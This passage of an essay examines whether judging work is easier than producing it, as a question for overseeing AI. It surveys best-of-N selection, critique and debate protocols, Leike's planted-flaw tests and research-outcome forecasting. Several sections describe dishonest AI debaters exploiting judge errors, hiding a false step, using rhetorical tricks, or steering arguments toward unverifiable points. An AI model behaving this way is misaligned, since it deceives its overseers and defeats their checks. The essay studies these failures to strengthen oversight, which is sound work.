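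The larger model's stories may have differed more from one another, which would make it easier for any judge to tell which was better. Its advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it has better taste. According to Motwani and colleagues, earlier work by Song and colleagues also found that the gap grows with model size on tasks whose answers can be checked.

The main weakness of the test is that it again uses GPT-5.2's verdict as the measure of quality. If GPT-5.2 and the small models both judge ornate metaphors favourably, the small models will appear to recognise quality when they are only recognising ornate metaphors.

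There is some evidence that GPT-5.2's preferences resemble people's. People preferred stories from Motwani and colleagues' trained model to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 69.3% and 73.9% of the time on two sets of prompts. On the first set, two other judges also favored the trained model, but less often: DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%. These comparisons were between two different models, and drafts from a single model may be harder to tell apart.

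People are an imperfect standard too. The three annotators, all with professional experience of creative writing, agreed in pairs on 77–85% of their overall choices, with a kappa of 0.55. The best-of-N test would still be worth repeating with people judging the chosen stories, to remove the suspicion that language models are only agreeing with one another.

### Do people who do badly also judge badly?

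Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, claimed that doing something well often takes the same skills as recognising who has done it well. Somebody who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when others do. If this were true in general, people could rarely judge work much better than their own.

In one experiment, 65 students at Cornell University rated how funny 30 jokes were. The researchers scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of professional comedians, and asked the students how good they were at recognising what is funny. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th.

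The students in this experiment judged jokes but didn't write any, so it doesn't show whether judging jokes is easier than writing them. Nor does it support the claim, sometimes based on it, that people who can't do a task can't judge it. The students who judged badly didn't know it, which is a good reason not to choose judges by asking them how good they are. The standard used to score the students was also a little shaky. Eight comedians supplied ratings, and the researchers dropped one whose ratings didn't correlate positively with the others'.

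Critics have also disputed the claim about self-knowledge, pointing to regression to the mean. Self-estimates follow real skill only loosely, so people at the bottom and the top will both tend to place themselves nearer the middle than they are. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone should produce equally large errors at both ends, but the bottom quarter's error was much larger.

General optimism can explain the difference, though. On average, the students put themselves at the 66th percentile, 16 points above the actual average of 50. The bottom quarter overestimated by 46 points, 30 more than this general optimism accounts for. If regression also lowered the top quarter's estimates by 30 points, the same 16 points of optimism would leave them underestimating by only 14. The bottom quarter would then seem much worse at judging themselves, even if all the students were equally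 optimistic and had equally limited self-knowledge.

Later work mostly supports the critics. *Skill and self-knowledge* measured skill in a separate block of trials, so that an unlucky score couldn't make somebody look both unskilled and overconfident. The researchers still found the familiar pattern, but attributed it overwhelmingly to the performance scores. Any deficit in people's ability to assess themselves had a negligible effect or a slight one in the opposite direction. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also give a statistical explanation, based partly on the fact that people at the bottom of a scale have little room to underestimate themselves. For creative work, the title of one study gives the result: *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*.

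These criticisms have less force against another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, which didn't rely on what people thought of themselves. They invited the best and worst performers on a grammar test to grade other people's answers, and the worst performers graded less accurately. This is evidence that producing and judging can need the same knowledge. But in a grammar test, choosing the correct sentence and recognising it are almost the same act, whereas a reader who could never write a good essay may still notice that one is boring.

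### Who can tell which circus act will succeed

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) studied work with no right answer. He had 339 circus professionals each watch ten videos of new acts and predict how much audiences would like, share and financially support them. Some of the professionals created acts, some were managers who decided which acts to put on, and some did both. Berg compared their predictions with the responses of 13,248 audience members.

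Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they overrated their own acts. According to Lee's (2016) account for Stanford's business school, managers tended to undervalue novel acts and prefer conventional ones, although most of them had once been creators. People who did both jobs were more accurate than those who only managed.

The study also included 150 people from outside the circus, as INSEAD Knowledge reports. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss* says the managers did no better than ordinary observers. So years of choosing acts gave the managers no advantage that this test could detect.

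A field study can't show that the job itself caused the difference, because people who stay creators may differ from people who become managers. Berg therefore ran an experiment that assigned people to roles at random. The "creators" thought up new products, while the "managers" described criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas by how well they would do with consumers, whose opinions Berg had already collected. The creators were more likely to put the best idea first.

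This result is a problem for anyone who relies on rubrics, because the people who did worse had just been writing criteria. Berg's explanation is that thinking up ideas makes people more open to unusual ones, while evaluating ideas makes them rely on what worked before. But the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so someone who simply favoured novelty would have ranked it first. That person might have chosen badly if the best idea had been conventional. The experiment shows that criteria can make a judge too conservative, but it doesn't show that judges do better without them.

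The circus study suggests that practice at producing can improve a person's judgement of other people's work, but it doesn't directly test whether judging is easier than producing. It also gives a reason to be careful with a model that picks among its own drafts, as in the fiction test, though a language model may not share a performer's attachment to their own act. The study measured quality by popularity with people who watched a video, so a manager who rejected a popular act because it was dangerous would have counted as wrong.

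### When experts and other readers disagree

Judging may be harder than it looks, because although most readers have an opinion, it can depend on how much they know. Students' ratings of poems, discussed earlier, had a correlation of only 0.22 with experts' ratings. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, found a similar split over AI-generated writing. Trained writers and ordinary readers compared passages by people and AI models without knowing which was which. When the models had only received instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human writing, while the ordinary readers' verdicts were mixed. When the researchers had further trained a model on a particular author's books, both groups shifted towards the AI's version.

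The experts may have noticed faults that the other readers missed. If so, finding faults in competent prose takes some of the skill needed to write it. Or the experts may have different tastes and were responding to a style they had learned to associate with AI. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without asking the experts to point out the faults and seeing whether the other readers then agree. In either case, developers who say that people can judge a system's writing should specify what kind of readers they mean.

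### Models that write better than they judge

Judging can also be harder than producing. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether models understood the kinds of text and images they could produce. The models often matched or beat people at producing them, but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options or answering questions about what they had produced. By contrast, a person who can write a good summary can normally answer questions about it.

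A year earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had compared models' ability to produce an answer, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what is wrong with an answer. Their results suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. So "judging" may cover more than one ability. A model may pick the better of two memos but be unable to tell the council why, in which case the council has to take the choice on trust.

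Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The papers are still useful as a warning against assuming that a model's abilities are related to each other in the same way as a person's.

Results from newer tests are mixed and depend mainly on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed much more closely with labels of objective correctness than with people's preferences between chatbot answers. Motwani and colleagues' small models could pick out better stories, as judged by GPT-5.2. But the LLM judge in Tutone and colleagues' study gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its ratings would not help in choosing among them. Asking the same judge to compare stories in pairs might have revealed preferences that did not show in its ratings.

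None of these tests quite has the design needed to answer the oversight question. A suitable test would give judges of known ability work from weaker, equal and stronger systems, and measure ρ separately for each. It would be good evidence for Leike's principle if ρ stayed high as the work got further beyond what the judges could produce. If ρ fell towards zero, the principle would fail where it matters most for oversight. For fuzzy tasks, the test would also need a standard of quality that doesn't come from judges of the same kind.

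### Failure, good work and novelty

The evidence gives different answers for different uses of a judge.

People are often better at spotting clear failures than at producing good work. A reader who couldn't write a decent essay on the Reformation can see that one is off topic, contradicts itself or stops in the middle. In such cases the differences in quality are large, and one flaw justifies rejection. The advantage shrinks when the failure isn't visible on the surface. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the major errors planted in the papers they read, although many of them presumably wrote competent papers themselves.

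Ranking good work is harder, and the selection formula helps to explain why. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 13.3 points. For essays whose quality has a standard deviation of 10, ρ is 10/√(10² + 13.3²), or 0.6, and choosing among ten essays gains 9.2 points. If somebody removes the weak essays and the rest have a standard deviation of only 5, the same judge, making errors of the same size, has a ρ of 0.35, and choosing among ten gains only 2.7 points. Halving the spread removes more than two thirds of the benefit. A committee picking papers for talks faces this problem. Developers will face it too when most of a system's drafts are competent, and they may then gain more from asking for drafts that differ than from asking for a larger number of them.

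The claim that judging is easier than producing has the least support when the task is to recognise valuable novelty. Motwani and colleagues argue that novelty should widen the gap, because a writer has to search for something both new and good, while a reader only has to evaluate it. But a reader can't tell whether an idea is new without knowing what others have done, and the reasons for thinking an idea good usually come from things that resemble it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes experiments by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues, who found that people say they value creativity but are less able to recognise a creative idea when a decision is uncertain. The circus managers' preference for conventional acts fits this finding.

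A machine can easily produce new ideas by combining existing ones at random. For a research group that wants an original direction, most of the difficulty may therefore be in judging which unusual proposal is worth two years of work.

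## Helping the judge with critiques, debate and smaller questions

A councillor who would never notice an unsuitable traffic forecast in a memo may see the problem when somebody points it out. If judges are often like this, a developer who can't find better judges may still get better verdicts by helping the ones available. Researchers have proposed three main ways to help. A model can criticise the work, two models can argue about it, or somebody can split the question into smaller ones.

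### How each procedure works

In critique, one model produces the work and another looks for flaws. For the memo that recommended charging drivers, a critic might report that the traffic forecast comes from a city with an underground railway, while this one has only buses. The judge then checks both facts and lowers the score. The judge has to check because critics can be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that earlier critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invented problems. Critics can also miss flaws, so a memo that draws no criticism may still be unsound.

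Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the second procedure in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which model said the most true and useful things. Developers train both models to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because dropping a line of argument counts as conceding it.

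The judge therefore has to decide only one narrow point about passports and can ignore the other facts about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The example also assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations once the relevant facts are known. If the judge can't decide between glaciers and beaches, settling the passport question won't help much.

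The third procedure is decomposition. Somebody splits a question into parts, then splits any part that is still too hard, until the judge can answer every piece. The answers must then combine into a verdict on the whole question. A rubric is a simple version of this. Debate also splits questions, but the judge looks only at the part in dispute, whereas in full decomposition somebody has to answer every part.

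### What the theorems prove

Irving and colleagues support debate with a result from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with H, a fixed procedure that runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. H can settle the problems in NP by checking one model's proposed solution, and every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two models that have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a procedure can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

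One such problem is counting the subsets of a list that add up to a target. Nobody knows a way to check the count that is always fast. Take 4, 11, 17, 23, 38 and the target 59 again. Only one subset works, but suppose Alice claims that two do. The judge asks her how many of them contain 38 and how many don't, and she says one of each. Bob disputes the one without 38, so Alice must say whether it contains 23. They continue through the list this way, with Bob disputing a false claim each time, until Alice is committed to a single subset, say 4, 11, 17 and 23. The judge adds it up and gets 55, not 59, so Bob wins.

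The method works because a wrong total has at least one wrong part, so Bob always has something to dispute. With 100 numbers, the debate needs only 100 splits. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

But the theorem guarantees a judge that makes debate work only when the problem's right answers are already fixed. A request for a good essay doesn't fix right answers, so we can't use the theorem to choose a judge for it. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and say that whether debate works with real people is an empirical question.

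Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model human judgement mathematically as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. Their motivating example is a model drafting a long contract, where every passage matters but paying experts to read the whole draft for each training example would cost too much. In one of their protocols, the first debater writes out every step of the reasoning, the second names one step that it says is wrong, and the human judges only that step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of questions the human must answer doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. They also improve on the earlier result by showing that the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

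Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle's answers vary at random. In their example, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out those with clear flaws. The first debater leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the second debater objects, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

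So the result of this dispute depends on what the raters say, not on whether the study is flawed. If nearly all of them would overlook a serious flaw, an honest debater has to predict that they will.

The number of ratings needed doesn't grow, but it can still be large. If a small shift in raters' opinions never changes the final result by more than the size of the shift, the protocol as printed would need about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. A practical version might need far fewer, because proofs of this kind are rarely written to find the smallest possible number.

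These theorems limit how often somebody has to ask a human, and they take the human's answers as final, like rulings. If we treat the answers as measurements instead, they can be wrong, and the debaters can exploit the errors. In a long contract, a dishonest debater needs only one clause that the human would misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

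Later theory has mostly looked at the resources debate needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate the judge has to read, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one model instead of two. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) again represents human judgement as an oracle and tries to limit how many questions it must answer. None of these papers provides a criterion of correctness for tasks that lack one, such as writing an essay.

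Theorists have also found that debate can fail even when the human's answers are right. A dishonest debater may split a question into parts, exactly one of which is false, in a way that prevents either debater from finding the false one with a practical amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to know which one is false. This may help with well-hidden errors, but not with a part that has no agreed standard.

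### Leike's dilemma

It is hard to test whether any of this helps real judges, and *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) explains why. A good test task should be real, so that the result matters outside the laboratory. It should be too hard for people to judge unaided, since otherwise they don't need help. It should also have a ground truth (a known right answer), so that researchers can tell whether the help worked. But when a task is real and people can't judge it unaided, usually nobody knows the right answer.

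His solution, which he credits to a colleague, is to deliberately insert a flaw into a real answer. Researchers show each judge either the original or the flawed version at random, and give only some of the judges help. They can then compare how often judges with and without help find the flaw. Medical journals used planted errors to test reviewers, and random assignment lets researchers use them to test the assistance.

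Somebody in Leike's audience objected that judges might learn to recognise tampering instead of flaws. For example, a model that helps the judge might detect a sentence whose style doesn't match the others. Leike agreed that avoiding such clues could be difficult.

The method also covers only part of what a judge of fuzzy work has to do. It is easy to put a false date into an essay on the printing press, but much harder to make the essay slightly less insightful and be sure the new version is worse. A judge could find every planted error in fifty research proposals and still be unable to tell which is most valuable.

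Leike also mentions comparing assisted non-experts with experts, but this works only while some experts can still judge the task reliably.

### Experiments with critics

In the summarisation study that Leike describes, people looked for flaws in summaries written by an AI model, by people, and by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Those who could read a model's critiques found more flaws in all three kinds, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. Judging summaries is a somewhat fuzzy task, so this is useful evidence. But finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because a reader who finds six small flaws in one summary and one serious flaw in another still has to decide which summary is worse.

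The next experiment also tested people's verdicts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) described how OpenAI trained a critic on code into which people had inserted bugs. The critic became better at finding inserted bugs, which isn't very surprising because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. The researchers then asked people to say which of a model's programs passed a set of tests, without running the programs. People with a critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

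He also described a way to make work easier to check. OpenAI trained one model to solve school maths problems correctly and to convince a small model that its solutions were right. It trained another to convince the small model of wrong solutions. The small model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging whether the first model's solutions were right. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions. So a developer who rewards only correctness may make the judge's job harder.

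### Experiments with debate

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the researchers chose the pixels at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. They then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine wrong digits for an image to count as a win.

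The programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, so the judge's main problem was missing information. Judges also lacked information in other early experiments, such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters quoted from a text that the judge could see only in part. The judges were able to work out the truth. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can see the whole passage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from finding the right quotation, whereas someone judging an essay can usually read all of it already.

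Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second said whether it agreed with the solution. Both argued their case, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which only the first model argues. They tried five combinations of models and measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, scored from 0 to 100. Debate raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three combinations, though one of these gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the other two, debate made no clear difference.

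Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. It failed in two of the five combinations tested. In both, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. Because they tested so few combinations, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis, and they say nobody knows whether it holds for fuzzier work.

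People have also judged debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

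The rise from 41% to 57.6% is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would give 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group started below chance. A debate that only made people unsure enough to guess would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%, more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% isn't clearly different from guessing.

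When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that a one-sided adviser can do harm. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 sessions with a single adviser and 448 with a debate. When the adviser argued against what the judge already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. For judges who had started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Debate made such harmful changes of mind less common, but an opponent doesn't remove the danger of persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical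 tricks moved verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

### Why questions with known answers show only so much

All of these debate experiments, and the tests with bugs and school maths, used questions with known answers. The researchers needed the answers to count how many verdicts were right, but judging questions with known answers is different from judging fuzzy work.

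When a question has a right answer, one side usually has better evidence, and debate can reveal that evidence. But two honest analysts may agree on every fact about the charge on drivers and still weigh the residents' interests differently. The judge will then learn exactly what they disagree about, which is useful, but no hidden passage or failing test will show which analyst is right.

These results still matter for fuzzy work because it contains many factual claims, and a judge who rejects more of the false ones will probably give better verdicts. The evidence supports using critics and debates to check a memo's forecast much more than it supports using them to decide whether the council should adopt the memo's recommendation.

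### Debates with no right answer

A few researchers have tested debate on questions that have no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They first asked four AI models for their own views, repeating and rewording the questions to see whether the views were stable. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

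Carro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could calculate the judge's accuracy, but they could still find faults in the procedure. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. This is recognisable as a fault without knowing the correct answer, because speaking order shouldn't decide a moral question. Having both debaters write their statements at the same time avoids this problem.

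Their other measurements are harder to interpret. The models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. But when another AI judge compared arguments directly, it rated the ones that went against the models' beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Without a right answer to check against, we can't tell which measure is more accurate.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial whose task is closer to choosing a research direction. Four people each read the same AI-written critique of a conference submission, rated the submission and gave their reasons. A larger trial of this design could show whether a shared critique makes reviewers agree more, but not whether it makes their ratings better, because they might all accept the same mistake in the critique.

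### When the smaller questions are still fuzzy

The judge's job is fairly easy if a debate or decomposition ends in questions that anybody can check, but Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, object that this often won't happen for the most important fuzzy tasks. For example, somebody assessing whether an AI system is safe may have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately altered model. That question is smaller than "Is the system safe?", but experts may still disagree on it, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues say that current proposals assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

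They reply that splitting still helps as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

Suppose the research group asks whether learning to read an AI system's intentions from its internal workings is a promising direction. The group might split this into five smaller questions.

| Smaller question | How a judge could answer it | Does it stay fuzzy? |
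|---|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone already published the main result? | Search the literature and read the closest papers | Hardly |
| 2. Can the method find an intention that somebody has planted in a small model? | Test it on models whose planted intentions the group doesn't know | No |
| 3. Can this group finish the work in two years? | Compare the plan with the budget, the staff and similar past projects | Partly |
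| 4. Would a method that works on small models work on much more capable ones? | Try several sizes of model and extrapolate | Yes |
| 5. If it worked, how much would it add to safety beyond better tests of behaviour? | Weigh the arguments of people who disagree | Yes |

The group may be able to reject the direction on either of the first two questions alone, if somebody has already published the result or the method can't find even a planted intention. The fourth question remains a matter of judgement, but experiments on several sizes of model would at least give the judges some evidence to argue from.

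The fifth question is hardly easier than the original. The group could split it again by asking which dangerous intentions a test of behaviour would miss, and how likely a capable system is to have them. The first of these is more definite, but the second may be as hard as any question the group started with.

Splitting a question can make the verdict worse, even if every part is easier than the whole. Suppose a judge would be right about the whole question 70% of the time and about each of its five parts 90% of the time, with independent errors. The judge would get all five parts right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the verdict depends on every answer, the judge needs to be right about 93% of the time on each part to match the original 70%. The odds are better when one wrong answer doesn't change the verdict, as when the group misjudges its schedule by a month. The calculation is less exact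 when the answers share assumptions, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle well.

The group also has to decide how to weigh the five answers together. The direction might be new, workable on small models and affordable, but doubtful on the last two questions. One member might think a small chance of reading a dangerous system's intentions is worth two years, while another might prefer the more certain gains from better tests. If two models debated the choice, the one with the weaker case would have an incentive to steer the debate towards the fifth question, where the judge can check the least.

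## Comparing verdicts with later results

Work that can't be tested when it is submitted may become partly testable later, so when argument can't settle a question, the research group can sometimes wait for results. Suppose its members disagree about whether learning to read an AI system's intentions will prove useful. They can write down what they expect to happen and by when, start the work, and compare their expectations with the results.

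A policy never gets a final test, as Rittel and Webber pointed out, but some claims in a policy memo do. So it helps to sort the parts of a task by when their results arrive.

| | Soon | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of research direction** | Whether the method finds an intention planted in a small model | What the programme has produced after two years | What the other programme would have produced |
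| **Memo on charging drivers** | How many drivers pay in the first month | Whether asthma attacks fall over five years | What would have happened on the same streets without the charge |
| **Advice on the job abroad** | Whether the visa rules are as the chatbot described them | Whether the person is glad of the decision a year later | How the year would have gone if they had chosen differently |

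A developer can test a judge on the first column often and with little effort. Testing it on the second requires waiting, and waiting doesn't help with the third. The table leaves out the essay because later events don't affect how good it is.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers of a research proposal partly guess how its experiments will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked these guesses by having people carry out the proposals. In an earlier study, they had asked experts to rate ideas from human researchers and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without saying which were which. The experts rated the AI's ideas higher.

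For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could name preferred topics but got their idea at random. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers then scored without knowing where the idea came from.

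| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after people had carried them out. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The human ideas' final lead could still be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. So the study is good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

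The reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers who read a proposal often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. With the finished paper, they could see that the method hardly beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run, or that the paper lacked an obvious comparison. The researchers had also replaced the human evaluations promised in six of the AI's proposals with cheaper automatic ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

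A funding body would also want to know whether the higher-rated ideas turned out better. For the overall score, the correlation between the ratings before and after was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With only 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The study therefore provides no evidence that the first ratings helped identify the better ideas, but it is too small to rule that out.

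The later result here was also a panel's verdict, though a better informed one. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about the ideas that current systems produce, and stronger evidence about the reviewers, who had to judge methods that nobody had tried.

### Predicting which idea will do better

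Predictions about which of two methods will score higher on a set of benchmarks can be checked against the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked people and AI systems to predict which method scored higher. Five experts in language processing, from a pool of 25, judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching older papers, was right on 29, or 64.4%.

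The average expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more than chance would produce. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 68.75% of the time on average.

The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and a group about to commit two years would look more closely. The 45 pairs were also a difficult selection. On all 1,585 test pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time.

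Without special training, the models of that time scored around 50%. That may understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

Later work has confirmed that training on past results helps. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on them picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Another version, which gave reasons for its choice, reached 71.35%. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that records of earlier experiments improved models' ranking of untried changes in the same setting, raising the rank correlation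 by 0.27. Adding such records could help more than switching models.

Current models seem to have some of this ability without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted how much each of 269 changes would raise or lower a program's score on eight machine learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results.

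The square root of that second figure, 0.49, is 0.7. This is ρ, the correlation between score and quality, in the formula for the value of choosing among drafts. A developer who let this model choose among ten changes would expect 70% of the gain from a perfect choice. With Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, the developer would expect 36%.

In practice, the gain would probably be smaller. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get results in both directions. This probably spread the results out and made them easier to tell apart. A research group, however, chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variance on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds.

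Researchers usually run more than one experiment, using what they learn from each to choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by having models and 24 human experts direct a series of experiments on eight problems. A separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts 2.3 times as fast, measured in computing time (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

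Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and assigned them to the participants instead of asking which problems were worth solving. Their result is encouraging for the first column of the table, but it doesn't show that a model can choose well between two programmes whose first useful results are two years away.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Policy advice has been tested this way for longer. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. He asked, for example, whether a country's leadership would change or whether its economy would grow faster, slower or at the same rate. They answered in probabilities, which he later compared with what happened.

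In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts had done little better on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range forecasts, while those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily did better.

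When their forecasts failed, many experts said they had almost been right, or that the event would still happen later. Some of them may have been correct. But a judge who can always say this will never learn from the results, so the judge has to specify the predicted outcome and its date beforehand.

Later tournaments had more hopeful results. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, had several teams compete to forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project found that a short course in reasoning with probabilities made people more accurate, and so did working in teams. It put the top 2% or so of its forecasters into teams of their own, and they continued to do well in later years, so their success wasn't just luck.

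The two results are compatible. Most tournament questions had an answer within a year, and the forecasters could update their probabilities as news came in. Tetlock's earlier study included forecasts five or ten years ahead, and nobody did very well on those. An analyst's excellent tournament record is therefore some reason to trust their forecast of next year's traffic, but much less reason to trust their forecast of what the city centre will look like in 2040.

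### What a good forecast says about the advice

The memo recommends a charge because its author believes that the charge will reduce traffic. That belief combines two forecasts:

effect of the charge = traffic with the charge − traffic without it.

Suppose the analyst predicts 80,000 cars a day with the charge and 100,000 without it. The city introduces the charge and counts 80,000 cars a day, as predicted. But fuel prices doubled that year, and without the charge there would have been 82,000. The charge therefore removed 2,000 cars a day, not the 20,000 the analyst predicted. The city can't detect this error by counting cars, because it can't observe the traffic there would have been without the charge.

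The council can estimate the missing number from similar cities that had the same fuel prices and no charge. This is much better than having no estimate, but it relies on another judgement, about which cities are similar, instead of a count.

If the council rejects the memo, nobody will learn how accurate the memo's forecast of 80,000 was. An analyst whose advice the council usually ignores will therefore have very little track record, whether the advice is good or bad.

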